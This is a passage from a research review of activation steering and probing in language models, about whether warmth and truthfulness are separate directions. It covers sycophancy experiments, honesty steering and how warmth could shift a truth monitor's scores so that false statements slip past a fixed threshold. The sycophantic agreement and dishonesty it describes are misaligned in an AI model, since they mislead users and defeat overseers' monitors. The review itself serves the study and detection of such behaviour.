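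Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose one question gives the difference (1, 3) and another gives (1, −3). Their average, (1, 0), has a cosine of only 0.32 with either, so adding it makes only a small part of the change each question needs. Steering also worked better when the two kinds of answer were far apart along the vector relative to their scatter. Braun concludes that vectors fail when a single line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

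Braun also extracted vectors for the same behaviours using seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. The cosine between a warmth vector and a truth vector could therefore change with the wording of the prompt while the behaviour stays much the same.

Irrelevant differences in the examples can also weaken a vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) broke activations down into component features and kept only those that differed most between the two sets of examples. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, the filtered vectors changed two to five more replies out of 50 than the plain difference of means did. The gain was small, but success usually fell as the researchers put the discarded features back, which supports their explanation that those features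 weaken the vector.

Other failures depend on the trait and the steering strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that as strength increases, expression of a trait first rises and then falls, while coherence drops throughout. Expression of personality traits peaks lower and fades sooner than that of stylistic traits. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), formal and informal tone were among the ten easiest traits to steer in both models tested. A warmth vector might therefore mostly make a model more casual, and at high strengths it might cause errors by making the text incoherent. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently outweighed steering.

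### How a convincing direction disappeared

A direction can also come from chance alone when there are few examples. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* looked in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B for a signal, just before the model's second answer, that it was about to give up a correct first answer. In a pilot with 52 exchanges, a difference-of-means vector seemed to work well, scoring 0.81. But each activation contained about 30 times as many numbers as there were exchanges, enough to fit almost any labels. The researchers then tested whether the signal was real.

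1. They asked trivia questions, challenged each answer with one of four scripted objections, and kept the exchanges in which the first answer was correct. Another model judged the final answer, because searching for the right word fails on replies such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus".
2. They compared exchanges in which the model switched to a wrong answer with exchanges on the same question in which it kept the right one. Averaging these differences over questions stops the vector from encoding which topics are difficult.
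3. They tested the vector only on questions that had played no part in computing it. Holding out single exchanges would not be enough, since exchanges about the same question are nearly identical.
4. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole analysis.
5. They used the same method to detect whether the prompt contained an objection at all, a difference that must be present in the activations.
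6. They had decided in advance that a usable direction must score at least 0.70 and lie more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

| Score | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the questions used to find the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Detecting an objection, on held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

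Neither direction came near 0.70, and Llama's was indistinguishable from chance. In the pilot, the impressive 0.81 became 0.53 on held-out questions.

The result shows that a small sample can easily produce a false direction, but it doesn't show that these models lack any internal signal for giving in. The check in step 5 was very easy because an objection adds a whole sentence to the prompt, so the method might still miss a subtler signal. The researchers also looked only at the residual stream at one position. Genadi and colleagues had better results steering attention heads, in somewhat larger models.

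### What a sound test of warmth and truth needs

The most important control is to vary warmth and truth independently. For each question, the examples should include all four combinations, as in these replies about the capital of France:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | So glad you asked. It's Paris. | So glad you asked. It's London. |
| Cold | You should know this. It's Paris. | You should know this. It's London. |

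If WT, WF, CT and CF are the average activations for warm true, warm false, cold true and cold false replies, the two vectors are

warmth = ½(WT + WF − CT − CF)

truth = ½(WT + CT − WF − CF)

In a crossed design, each vector averages over the other property, so an imbalance in the examples doesn't mix the two. Without crossing, even a slight imbalance affects the measured overlap. The warm models in the Oxford study made about 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals, so a warmth vector computed from the two sets of replies would contain about −0.074 times the truth vector (true minus false). If warmth and truth were perpendicular and equally strong, this alone would give a cosine of −0.074, more than four times the typical chance value in 4,096 dimensions.

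The four averages also allow a test that the cosine can't replace:

(WT − WF) − (CT − CF)

The interaction between warmth and truth is zero if true and false replies differ by the same amount in warm and cold wording. If the difference is smaller in warm wording, warmth weakens the truth signal, even if the warmth and truth vectors are perpendicular.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can fail without crossed examples. In a simple game, Gemma 2 9B had to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, almost perfectly backwards. With an ally, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so nothing in the training data separated them. A probe trained on both kinds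 of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples, which may have contributed. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may only have detected a copy of it.

Crossing warmth with truth doesn't remove a third property that correlates with both. If warm replies are longer than cold ones and true replies are longer than false ones, length will still make the two vectors overlap. The replies above all have six words, but longer texts are harder to match in length. Researchers could run Namjoo and colleagues' six-cue audit on both contrasts before recording any activations.

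Steering experiments also need random control vectors that change the activations by the same amount as the vector being tested. Jisun's first random vectors were shorter than the empathy vectors and barely changed the text, so they were a weak comparison. Jisun then used 12 random vectors of equal length, and the resonance vector outperformed all of them in Qwen and Llama. But with 12 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/13, or about 0.077, and reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 controls.

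The test should cover topics that played no part in finding the directions. Medical questions are an obvious choice, since warm training raised errors most on them. Researchers comparing prompts should also score them all with one fixed probe. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the apparent variation came from retraining the probe for each version, which produced scores from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

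Finally, the test should include several models, because emotion and truth can interact differently in each. In the capitulation study, Qwen gave up 50% of its correct answers when the user doubted them and 38% when the user said the answer was upsetting. For Llama, the figures were 38% and 52%. A direction that detects a property when transferred to another model may also not be as effective at changing that property. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between models, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, but steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect.

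## Changing warmth without changing truthfulness

If a model encodes warmth and truthfulness separately, researchers should be able to make it warmer without making it less accurate. The three views predict different results when researchers try this.

If warmth and truthfulness share a scale, researchers can't change one without changing the other. Adding warmth makes the model accept more claims, and removing the truth component from a warmth vector also removes much of the warmth. If the directions are separate, a well-made warmth vector has little truth component to remove and should not affect accuracy even without this edit. If warmth acts through agreement, removing the truth component shouldn't help, because the errors arise in a later step. Researchers would have to remove the agreement component instead, which might make the replies colder.

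So far, the nearest attempts have steered warmth together with sycophancy, literary style together with truth, and honesty on its own.

### Removing one direction from another

The usual way to take one direction out of another is orthogonalisation. If w is a warmth vector and t a truth vector, both of length 1, the cleaned warmth vector is

w′ = w − (w·t)t

Its dot product with t is w·t − (w·t)(t·t) = 0, so adding w′ to an activation leaves the truth coordinate where it was. How much of the warmth vector survives depends on the cosine ρ = w·t, because

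|w′|² = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

and w′ therefore has length √(1 − ρ²). The cosine between sycophancy and truth that Genadi and colleagues measured averaged 0.22 in size. At that value, w′ keeps 0.98 of its length, so the cleaning costs almost nothing. The most similar traits in the experiments of Ogasawara and colleagues were seeking power and being willing to coordinate with other AI systems, with a cosine of 0.87. At that value, only 0.49 remains. Pushing as hard as before would mean doubling w′, which would also double any irrelevant differences between the examples that it still contains.

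Even a perfect w′ keeps only one truth coordinate fixed at one layer. The added warmth may still lead to agreement in later layers or move the activation along other dimensions of truth.

### A warmth vector from answers with the same facts

Ogasawara and colleagues built their warmth vector from a new dataset of 1,000 prompts. Each prompt has five answers, from very cold to very warm, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro or Claude Opus 5. The five answers had to keep the same facts, certainty, recommendations and degree of agreement with the user. This improves on the Oxford rewrites, in which warmth came with validation of the user. The steering vector uses only the very cold and very warm answers, and the very cold ones are harsh enough to show contempt.

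Another model, GPT-6 Astra, checked the answers without seeing their warmth labels and found that 94.7% kept all the required facts. For 503 prompts, a correct answer had to contradict the user's belief, and no answer at any level of warmth endorsed that belief. In 6,100 checks of individual facts, 260 facts were missing or incomplete and 12 were contradicted. The researchers did not read every answer, so these figures depend on GPT-6 Astra's judgement.

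Length remains a problem because the very warm answer was longer than the very cold one for 79.5% of prompts, by 7.7 words on average. A classifier that saw only the word count identified 23.6% of the five levels correctly, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. This result understates the problem for steering, because when only the two extremes are compared, picking the longer answer as the warm one would be right about 80% of the time. That difference in length is enough to make this vector overlap with a truth vector whose examples also differ in length.

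A classifier that also counted sentences, punctuation and words such as "we" and "you" identified 43.1% of the levels. These added cues are harder to call mistakes, because addressing the reader directly is part of what makes a reply friendly. Removing every such cue would remove some warmth.

### Less sycophancy made the model colder

Ogasawara and colleagues then steered Llama 2 7B Chat with this vector and a sycophancy vector. The sycophancy questions came from Anthropic's set about language technology. Each test question had two possible answers, and the scores appear to be the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer. The last two rows of the table give results for versions of the team's new method.

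| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Add warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised, coordinates set to a target | 51.5 | 43.0 |

After losing its sycophancy, the model preferred the very cold answer on almost three quarters of the questions. This resembles the harshness that appeared in Claude after researchers subtracted the "loving" vector. General disruption can't fully explain this preference, because a model choosing at random would score about 50 for warmth, not 26.5. The sycophancy score of 46 is more ambiguous, because a model would match the user's opinion about half the time whether it was ignoring that opinion or guessing.

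Adding warmth barely changed sycophancy, but the test was weak because sycophancy started near its ceiling and the warmth score rose by only 4.5 points. A high starting point also makes a large decrease easier. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 test configurations, with larger reductions where it had started higher (a correlation of 0.75). Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because the three best-performing models all ended near 25%, and a model that starts at 76% must fall further to get there than one that starts at 50%.

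The joint results suggest that the high baseline hid some of warmth's effect on sycophancy. With sycophancy already down to 46, steering toward warmth by plain addition raised it to 51.5. Ogasawara and colleagues treat this 5.5-point difference as small, but the same step raised warmth by only 3.5 points. All the scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 questions, so the rise in sycophancy would be 11 answers. Subtracting the warmth vector from the unsteered model would be a better test, since sycophancy would have plenty of room to fall.

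The two answers in a warmth question are meant to contain the same facts, and the sycophancy questions test whether the model sides with the user, so none of these scores measures accuracy. The results support a link between warmth and agreement, as the third view predicts, but they can't show whether adding warmth changes the model's accuracy.

### Why the orthogonalised results differ from plain steering

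Adding one vector and subtracting another is a poor way to raise one trait while lowering the other when the vectors overlap. Suppose the sycophancy vector is s = (1, 0) and the warmth vector is w = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Adding w and subtracting s moves the activation by (−0.4, 0.8). That is only 0.4 units towards warmth and 0.4 away from sycophancy, because each push cancels 60% of the other. Moving a full unit in both respects takes a push of (−1, 2), which is 2.5 times as long and therefore more likely to spoil the text.

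The method that Ogasawara and colleagues describe in their main text is a change of coordinates, and this alone doesn't solve the problem. It writes an activation as

x = r + aₛs + a_w w

where r is perpendicular to both vectors, and aₛ and a_w are the activation's sycophancy and warmth coordinates. Each trait now has its own coordinate. But if we add c to the warmth coordinate and rebuild the activation, we get

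r + aₛs + (a_w + c)w = x + cw

This is identical to steering with the original warmth vector. The new coordinates are independent by definition, but the cosine between s and w in the model is unchanged.

The version that scored 43.0 sets the coordinates, whereas plain steering adds to them. It moves the sycophancy coordinate to a target based on the non-sycophantic examples and the warmth coordinate to one based on the warm examples, so an activation that is already warm moves much less than a cold one. The change of coordinates lets the method meet both targets at once, because setting the second trait no longer partly undoes the first.

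Results for other traits suggest that most of the benefit comes from setting a target. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how far they could shift one trait while also steering a correlated one, and averaged the range over ten such combinations. When they steered the correlated trait down, the range was 1.55 with plain addition and 3.22 with targets, with or without the new coordinates. When they steered it up, the range was 1.79 with plain addition, 3.04 with targets alone and 3.51 with targets and the new coordinates.

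The version that scored 42.0 is harder to explain. The paper calls it orthogonal addition but does not define the term. Its appendix on warmth describes removing the projection of one vector onto the other, as in the formula for w′. That would change the vector being added, which could explain why the result differs from plain steering. The method also gives each vector its own range of strengths, so "full strength" may mean a different amount of steering for each vector.

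Either way, the improvement is limited, because the model still preferred the very cold answer on more than half of the questions. Some of the rise from 30 towards 50 could also reflect less consistent choices. Judging free-text replies would help show whether it does, but Ogasawara and colleagues used an AI judge only for other traits, such as power-seeking. The method also worked less well on Qwen3 8B. Compared with plain addition, it widened the average range from 0.54 to 0.69 when the other trait was steered down, but narrowed it from 0.62 to 0.38 when the other trait was steered up.

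Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the remaining interference to sycophantic and cold activations lying close together, even after orthogonalisation. Taken literally, this explanation predicts that moving away from sycophancy would also mean moving away from coldness, which is the opposite of what happened. The two groups of activations came from different sets of questions, and that may explain where they lie.

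In a further experiment, which involved truthfulness but not warmth, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness and away from toxicity and bias. Its score on TruthfulQA fell from 63.0 without steering to 54.0 with plain addition. Setting targets instead raised the score to 84.0, or to 78.5 with the new coordinates. A failed edit may therefore reflect how researchers applied a vector more than how the model represents the trait.

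### Separating literary style from truth

In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen1.5 14B Chat to write like Shakespeare or like the classical Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and found that this made the model give more false answers. When they asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans, the Shakespearean version answered that the parrot, the magpie and the canary have some ability, although no birds are known to do this.

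The researchers trained two linear probes on each attention head to find where style and truth interfere. One distinguished stylised from ordinary answers, and the other distinguished truthful from untruthful ones. Some heads were among those with the most accurate probes for both properties. In these shared heads, the style and truth vectors had larger absolute cosine similarities than in the remaining heads (p = 0.01, with a medium-to-large effect). In the remaining heads, the similarities were about as small as those between vectors from two different heads. Heads sensitive to style appeared throughout the model, while sensitivity to truth peaked in the middle layers.

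The method separates the two properties in the shared heads with a version of orthogonalisation that covers many dimensions.

1. Subtract the activation for each ordinary answer from the activation for its stylised version, and find the 64 directions that best capture these differences.
2. Do the same subtraction for truthful and untruthful answers, then remove the 64 style directions from the results.
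3. Find the main directions in what remains and use them as the truth directions.

While the model writes, the method pushes it along both sets of directions at once and adjusts the strength for each word. The preprint *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,000 pairs of answers for each style and 2,312 for truth.

The table shows the results for the Chinese style. The style score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how recognisable the style is, how well the answer keeps its meaning, and how fluent it is. In the first row, the model is not pushed along any style or truth directions.

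| Steering | Truthful and informative answers | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 0.004 |
| Style and truth, not separated | 31.9% | 0.110 |
| Style first, then truth in a second pass | 34.7% | 0.016 |
| Style and truth, separated | 50.0% | 0.155 |

Separating the directions recovered half of the truthfulness lost to steering and also made the style stronger. The percentages match 49 of 72 questions with no steering, 23 with unseparated steering and 36 with separated steering, so the gain from separation is probably about 13 answers.

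But the style vectors may still harm truthfulness, because the method removes style from the truth directions and leaves the style directions unchanged. Pushing along the style directions still moves an activation along the original truth directions as much as before. Much of the benefit may come from the added push towards truth no longer working against the style. To protect truth from warmth, it would make more sense to remove the truth directions from the warmth vector.

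The separation may also discard more of the truth signal than Shen and colleagues estimate. They calculate that removing K style directions from a space of d dimensions loses about K/d of the signal, which they call negligible because K is much smaller than d. But each head in this model outputs only 128 numbers, so removing 64 directions loses about half the signal. Removing 128 would leave no truth direction to steer along, because the style directions would span the head's whole output space. Yet at K = 128, 41.7% of answers were still truthful and informative, compared with 31.9% for unseparated steering. So part of the improvement probably comes from heads that style and truth don't share.

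One of the older methods in the comparison kept 59.7% of answers truthful and informative, more than the new method did, but only 7.5% of its answers were recognisably in the target style. An edit to warmth could likewise seem to preserve truthfulness only because it barely made the replies warmer.

Shakespearean English is also much further from a chatbot's normal writing than a friendly tone is, so steering toward it may do damage that steering toward warmth would not. The study's more useful finding for warmth is that interference can be concentrated in certain attention heads. A cosine similarity computed on the whole residual stream might not reveal that interference, and editing only a few components might avoid it.

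*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) offers a way to make such edits. It computes the cosine between a steering vector and the average output of each attention head or MLP neuron. It strengthens the components whose output points along the vector, weakens those whose output points against it, and leaves the rest unchanged. With performance on other tasks held equal, this improved truthfulness by 9.8% more than the best steering method did. The same approach could change the heads that affect warmth while skipping those that also affect truthfulness, but the experiments covered only safety, truthfulness and shorter reasoning.

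### Side effects across other behaviours

Interference between traits is common in steering, so a side effect of a warmth vector wouldn't necessarily reveal anything special about warmth. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such side effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used five steering methods to make the models more willing to answer harmful requests, less prone to hallucination or less biased, and tested them on 17 datasets. Their measure of entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on the datasets they weren't targeting:

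entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

If one of four scores changes by 10 points and the others stay the same, the entanglement is √(100/4) = 5 points. Squaring the changes makes improvements count as much as losses.

Social behaviours (including sycophancy) and moral and political judgements changed most, whatever the researchers were steering. In the most affected of these categories, average entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning ability changed by less than 2% in every case. If sycophancy shifts under many kinds of steering, a rise after adding warmth is weak evidence of a specific link between the two, unless unrelated vectors of the same strength have less effect. Because reasoning changed so little, a model made warmer could also become much more sycophantic and still do well on standard tests of ability.

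The same steering can also have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

Siu and colleagues found two ways to reduce the side effects of steering. The first was to reject vectors that noticeably changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. The second was to steer only on prompts that seemed to need it. For harmful requests, this was as effective as steering on every prompt and had fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones. Warmth may have the same problem, since almost any prompt could receive a warm reply.

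### Honesty steering as a repair

Researchers could leave the warmth in place and push the model back towards honesty, instead of cleaning the warmth vector. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried this kind of repair on dishonest models, but not on warm ones. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6 27B.

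The honesty direction came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and a user then asked about it. The instructions told the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect, and were otherwise identical. A linear probe trained on the two sets of replies gave a direction v and a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations.

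Uniform steering adds v to every activation. Herbster and colleagues also tried two selective methods, which act only on an activation h whose coordinate c = v·h lies below the boundary. One moves the coordinate to a target value k on the honest side, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

target: h′ = h + (k − c)v

mirror: h′ = h + 2(m − c)v

At this strength, the mirror method moves an activation from 3 units below the boundary to 3 units above it, but hardly moves one that is just below. On the MASK benchmark, the target method raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%.

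An honesty vector from the original model also worked after further training. Herbster and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama that had become less honest in general after being trained on risky financial advice. The model's MASK score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. This is encouraging because researchers could also apply an honesty vector from an original chatbot after training it to be warm. But the vector could help only where the warm model still represents the right answer.

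The direction seems to encode something besides honesty. In Llama, activations from ordinary questions and instructions fell near or below the boundary, although answering a general knowledge question isn't dishonest. The direction may partly separate confessions from other kinds of text, or 50 scenarios may have been too few to place the boundary correctly. The target method treated these ordinary activations as dishonest and moved them a long way. Its answers beat the unsteered model's answers in only about 9% of comparisons, while the mirror method's answers did so in about 42%. A rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality.

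The largest gains came in a game where "impostor" players must lie to the "crewmates" to win. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The impostors could also have lost because the loss of quality made them play badly, so the mirror result is better evidence of honesty.

For a warm chatbot, it matters more whether the honesty vector would make it colder. The honest replies volunteered unwelcome facts and the dishonest ones avoided them, so the vector may include a general bluntness. Herbster and colleagues could in principle have checked this, because they also built a compassion vector for the same models by comparing compassionate with dismissive replies to distressed users. But their main results only show how each vector affects its own trait, not the other one.

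In the compassion experiments, steering Llama selectively towards compassion largely preserved its performance on three general benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU, while uniform steering reduced it. This may not show that warmth can be added without losing accuracy, because the selective methods don't change activations that are already on the compassionate side of the boundary. If most activations from exam questions lie on that side, the model was barely steered when it answered them. The researchers were also restoring compassion to a model that had been told to be dismissive, whereas warm training makes an already friendly chatbot warmer.

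## Whether a warm model still represents the right answer, and what a monitor could read

Suppose a warm chatbot agrees with a user that the capital of France is London. If its activations still represent Paris as the capital, a truth probe could catch the error. If training for warmth has also changed how the model represents the claim, the probe may be wrong too. If the shared-scale view is right, warmth should mislead the probe. Under the other two views, the truth representation should survive, at least when the error comes from agreeing with the user.

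No published study seems to have run truth probes on a warm-trained model, and the probe evaluations described below don't compare warm and cold wordings of the same statement. The nearest evidence comes from the outputs of warm models and from probes on models that are sycophantic for other reasons.

### Honesty in warm-trained models

Shi and colleagues tested their warm models on 125 questions from the MASK honesty benchmark. The table shows honesty scores after training on the 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. In the last column, the tone of the training replies depended on the topic. For example, replies were direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support.

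| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone varied by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Always-warm training lowered honesty in all three models but hardly changed their accuracy on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. We would expect this if the models still represented the right answers but gave different ones under pressure. The Oxford models' scores on general benchmarks also stayed mostly intact, which fits this explanation.

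However, this experiment had no control with plain replies. The varied-tone models are only a partial control, because their training included firm replies to users who invited agreement, which may have taught honesty directly. The larger ShareGPT experiment had a plain control, and its warm models were more honest than its plain ones (in Llama 0.42 against 0.34, in Qwen 0.65 against 0.63, and in DeepSeek 0.57 against 0.42). So it isn't clear that warmth itself reduces honesty.

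### Where a user's opinion displaces the learned answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the layers at which a user's opinion takes effect. They tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, preceded by a wrong opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some, such as Pythia 6.9B, were older models without chat training and may not have known many of the answers to begin with.

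The researchers then examined Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a method called the logit lens. It takes the activation after each layer and applies the model's final step to it, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. If l is the resulting score for an option, its preference score is

preference = (l − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where "lowest" and "highest" refer to the four options. In Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first 10 layers. Without an opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19. With an opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead, and the correct one never gained a strong lead. This agrees well with the patching results of Chen and colleagues in the same model, where the opinion arrived before the model began to retrieve its answer.

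"Overridden" is therefore slightly misleading, since the model doesn't seem to reach the right answer and then switch. But the logit lens only shows which letter the model favors. The model could favor B while still representing the claim in B as false, and a truth probe might detect that.

Wang and colleagues also copied a late activation from the run without an opinion into the run with one. This cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. They report copying at layer 32, the last in this model, although they place the opinion's largest effect at around layer 23. Copying the last layer's activation is close to copying the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence of where the opinion first mattered.

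Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. Phrasing the opinion as "I believe" instead of "they believe" had a larger effect, raising agreement by 13.6 points on average. If the models had treated the opinion as evidence, a professor's view should have counted for more. The pattern looks more like a tendency to agree with the person in the conversation.

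### A signal that the user is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* offers more direct evidence that the truth representation survives. It compared activations at the end of prompts where the user stated a wrong answer with those where the user stated the right one. A probe built from this difference also distinguished true from false statements when there was no user opinion, scoring 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. So the larger models seem to represent a user's mistake much as they represent any other falsehood.

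This signal also appears to reduce sycophancy. When the researcher silenced the attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying in Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

Training against sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B, but the probe's score on true and false statements changed by less than 0.026, so the signal survived. Warm training might also make a model more agreeable without erasing the signal, but nobody has checked, and warm training pushes behaviour in the opposite direction.

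These results seem to conflict with those of Ying and colleagues, whose ordinary truth probes were close to chance on sycophantic answers, but the two studies tested different things. *LLMs Know They're Wrong* tested, before the model replied, whether the user's claim was wrong, while Ying and colleagues tested, as the model wrote its answer, whether that answer was a lie. A monitor for sycophancy may therefore work better if it checks the user's claim rather than the model's reply.

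### How agreement builds up during reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor more time to act. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was Falcon-H1R 7B. In each conversation, the user mentioned being unsure or having a personal stake, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko used only questions that the model usually got right without this pressure.

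To find the sentences that caused agreement, Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct from before − share correct from after

A sycophantic anchor is a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5. In one example, a tsunami had destroyed the user's grandmother's village, and the user suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation occur at tectonic plate boundaries. The model first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer. The logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer fell from +5.4 to −2.4. If this is the natural logarithm, the correct answer went from about 220 times as likely as the user's to about one-eleventh as likely.

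Linear probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer, with balanced accuracies of 74% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. Duszenko also used the activations to predict the log ratio, which measures how strongly the model leaned towards the user. A weighted sum of the activations explained 14% to 46% of the variance in this ratio, and a small neural network explained 48% to 74%. The activations therefore partly reveal how strongly the model agrees with the user, but much of that information doesn't lie along a single direction.

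The activations didn't always provide much more information than the text. With a lower importance threshold of 0.2, the probe scored 92% in the Llama model, while a classifier given only the text scored 77%. The two were about equal in both Qwen models, and the text classifier did better in Falcon (76% against 67%). Falcon combines a transformer with another design that keeps a separate internal state, and Duszenko suggests that the missing signal may be in that state.

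Duszenko concludes that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. This is clearest in the Llama model, where a probe scored 55% at the end of the prompt and 73% at the anchor. In the smallest Qwen model, the scores were 68% and 77%, so most of the detectable signal was present before the reasoning began.

The number of anchors also fits poorly with the idea that one sentence commits the model to an answer. The importances of the sentences in one piece of reasoning add up to the total fall in accuracy, which can't be more than 1. Yet Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in the Llama model, or at least ten on average for each conversation that had any. Accuracy must have recovered between them, which suggests that the model went back and forth.

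### What a warm shift does to a fixed threshold

Even if a warm model still represents the right answer, warmth can cause a truth probe to misclassify statements by shifting its scores. Suppose that, before any shift, the probe gives true statements an average score of +1 and false ones −1. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and a monitor flags everything below 0. The monitor will flag 16% of true statements and miss 16% of false ones.

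Now suppose warmth moves every activation by 2 units, the distance between the true and false averages. If the cosine between the warmth direction and the probe's direction is −0.22, every score changes by 2 × (−0.22) = −0.44. True statements now average 0.56 and false ones −1.44.

| Cosine between warmth and truth | True statements flagged | False statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
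| −0.22 | 29% | 7% |
| +0.22 | 7% | 29% |

The −0.22 is the average cosine that Genadi and colleagues measured between sycophancy and truth, so it is only a stand-in for the cosine between warmth and truth. A negative cosine makes the monitor raise more false alarms, but a positive one is more dangerous because the monitor raises fewer alarms as the model becomes warmer.

A stricter threshold is also sensitive to the shift. To flag only 1% of true statements, the monitor would need a threshold of about −1.33, which would catch 37% of false ones. A warm shift of −0.44 would raise the false alarm rate to 3%, and a shift of +0.44 would reduce the share of false statements caught to 22%.

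In all these cases, true and false statements are still 2 units apart, so the probe still scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time. Setting a new threshold on warm replies would solve the problem.

A new threshold would not help if warmth moved the scores of true and false statements closer together. If the average scores became +0.5 and −0.5, the monitor would flag 31% of true statements and miss 31% of false ones, and the ranking score would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. To distinguish a shift in scores from a loss of signal, researchers need to report both the ranking score and the errors at a threshold fixed in advance.

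### How well probes carry over to new topics, personas and models

Ying and colleagues trained truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics). Each probe also worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes did not work well on sycophantic lies unless their training data included them.

They also found a better predictor of transfer than the ordinary cosine. For two probes with weights a and b, it is

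aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same texts. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the cosine. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a probe trained on the test material follows the correct labels closely, so any probe that correlates with it will do well too. Still, the same correlation between a warmth probe and a truth probe should say more about a monitor's errors than their cosine does.

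Chat training seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Training a model to be warm is more training of the same kind, so it could lower the scores further.

Changing a model's persona causes other probe failures. von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models acting either as ordinary assistants or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as an astrologer. Most earlier probes seemed to work in Llama 3.3 70B, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the character prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to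 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33, while two others barely changed. Researchers studying warmth could easily make the same mistake by comparing a warm model's false answers with the original model's true ones.

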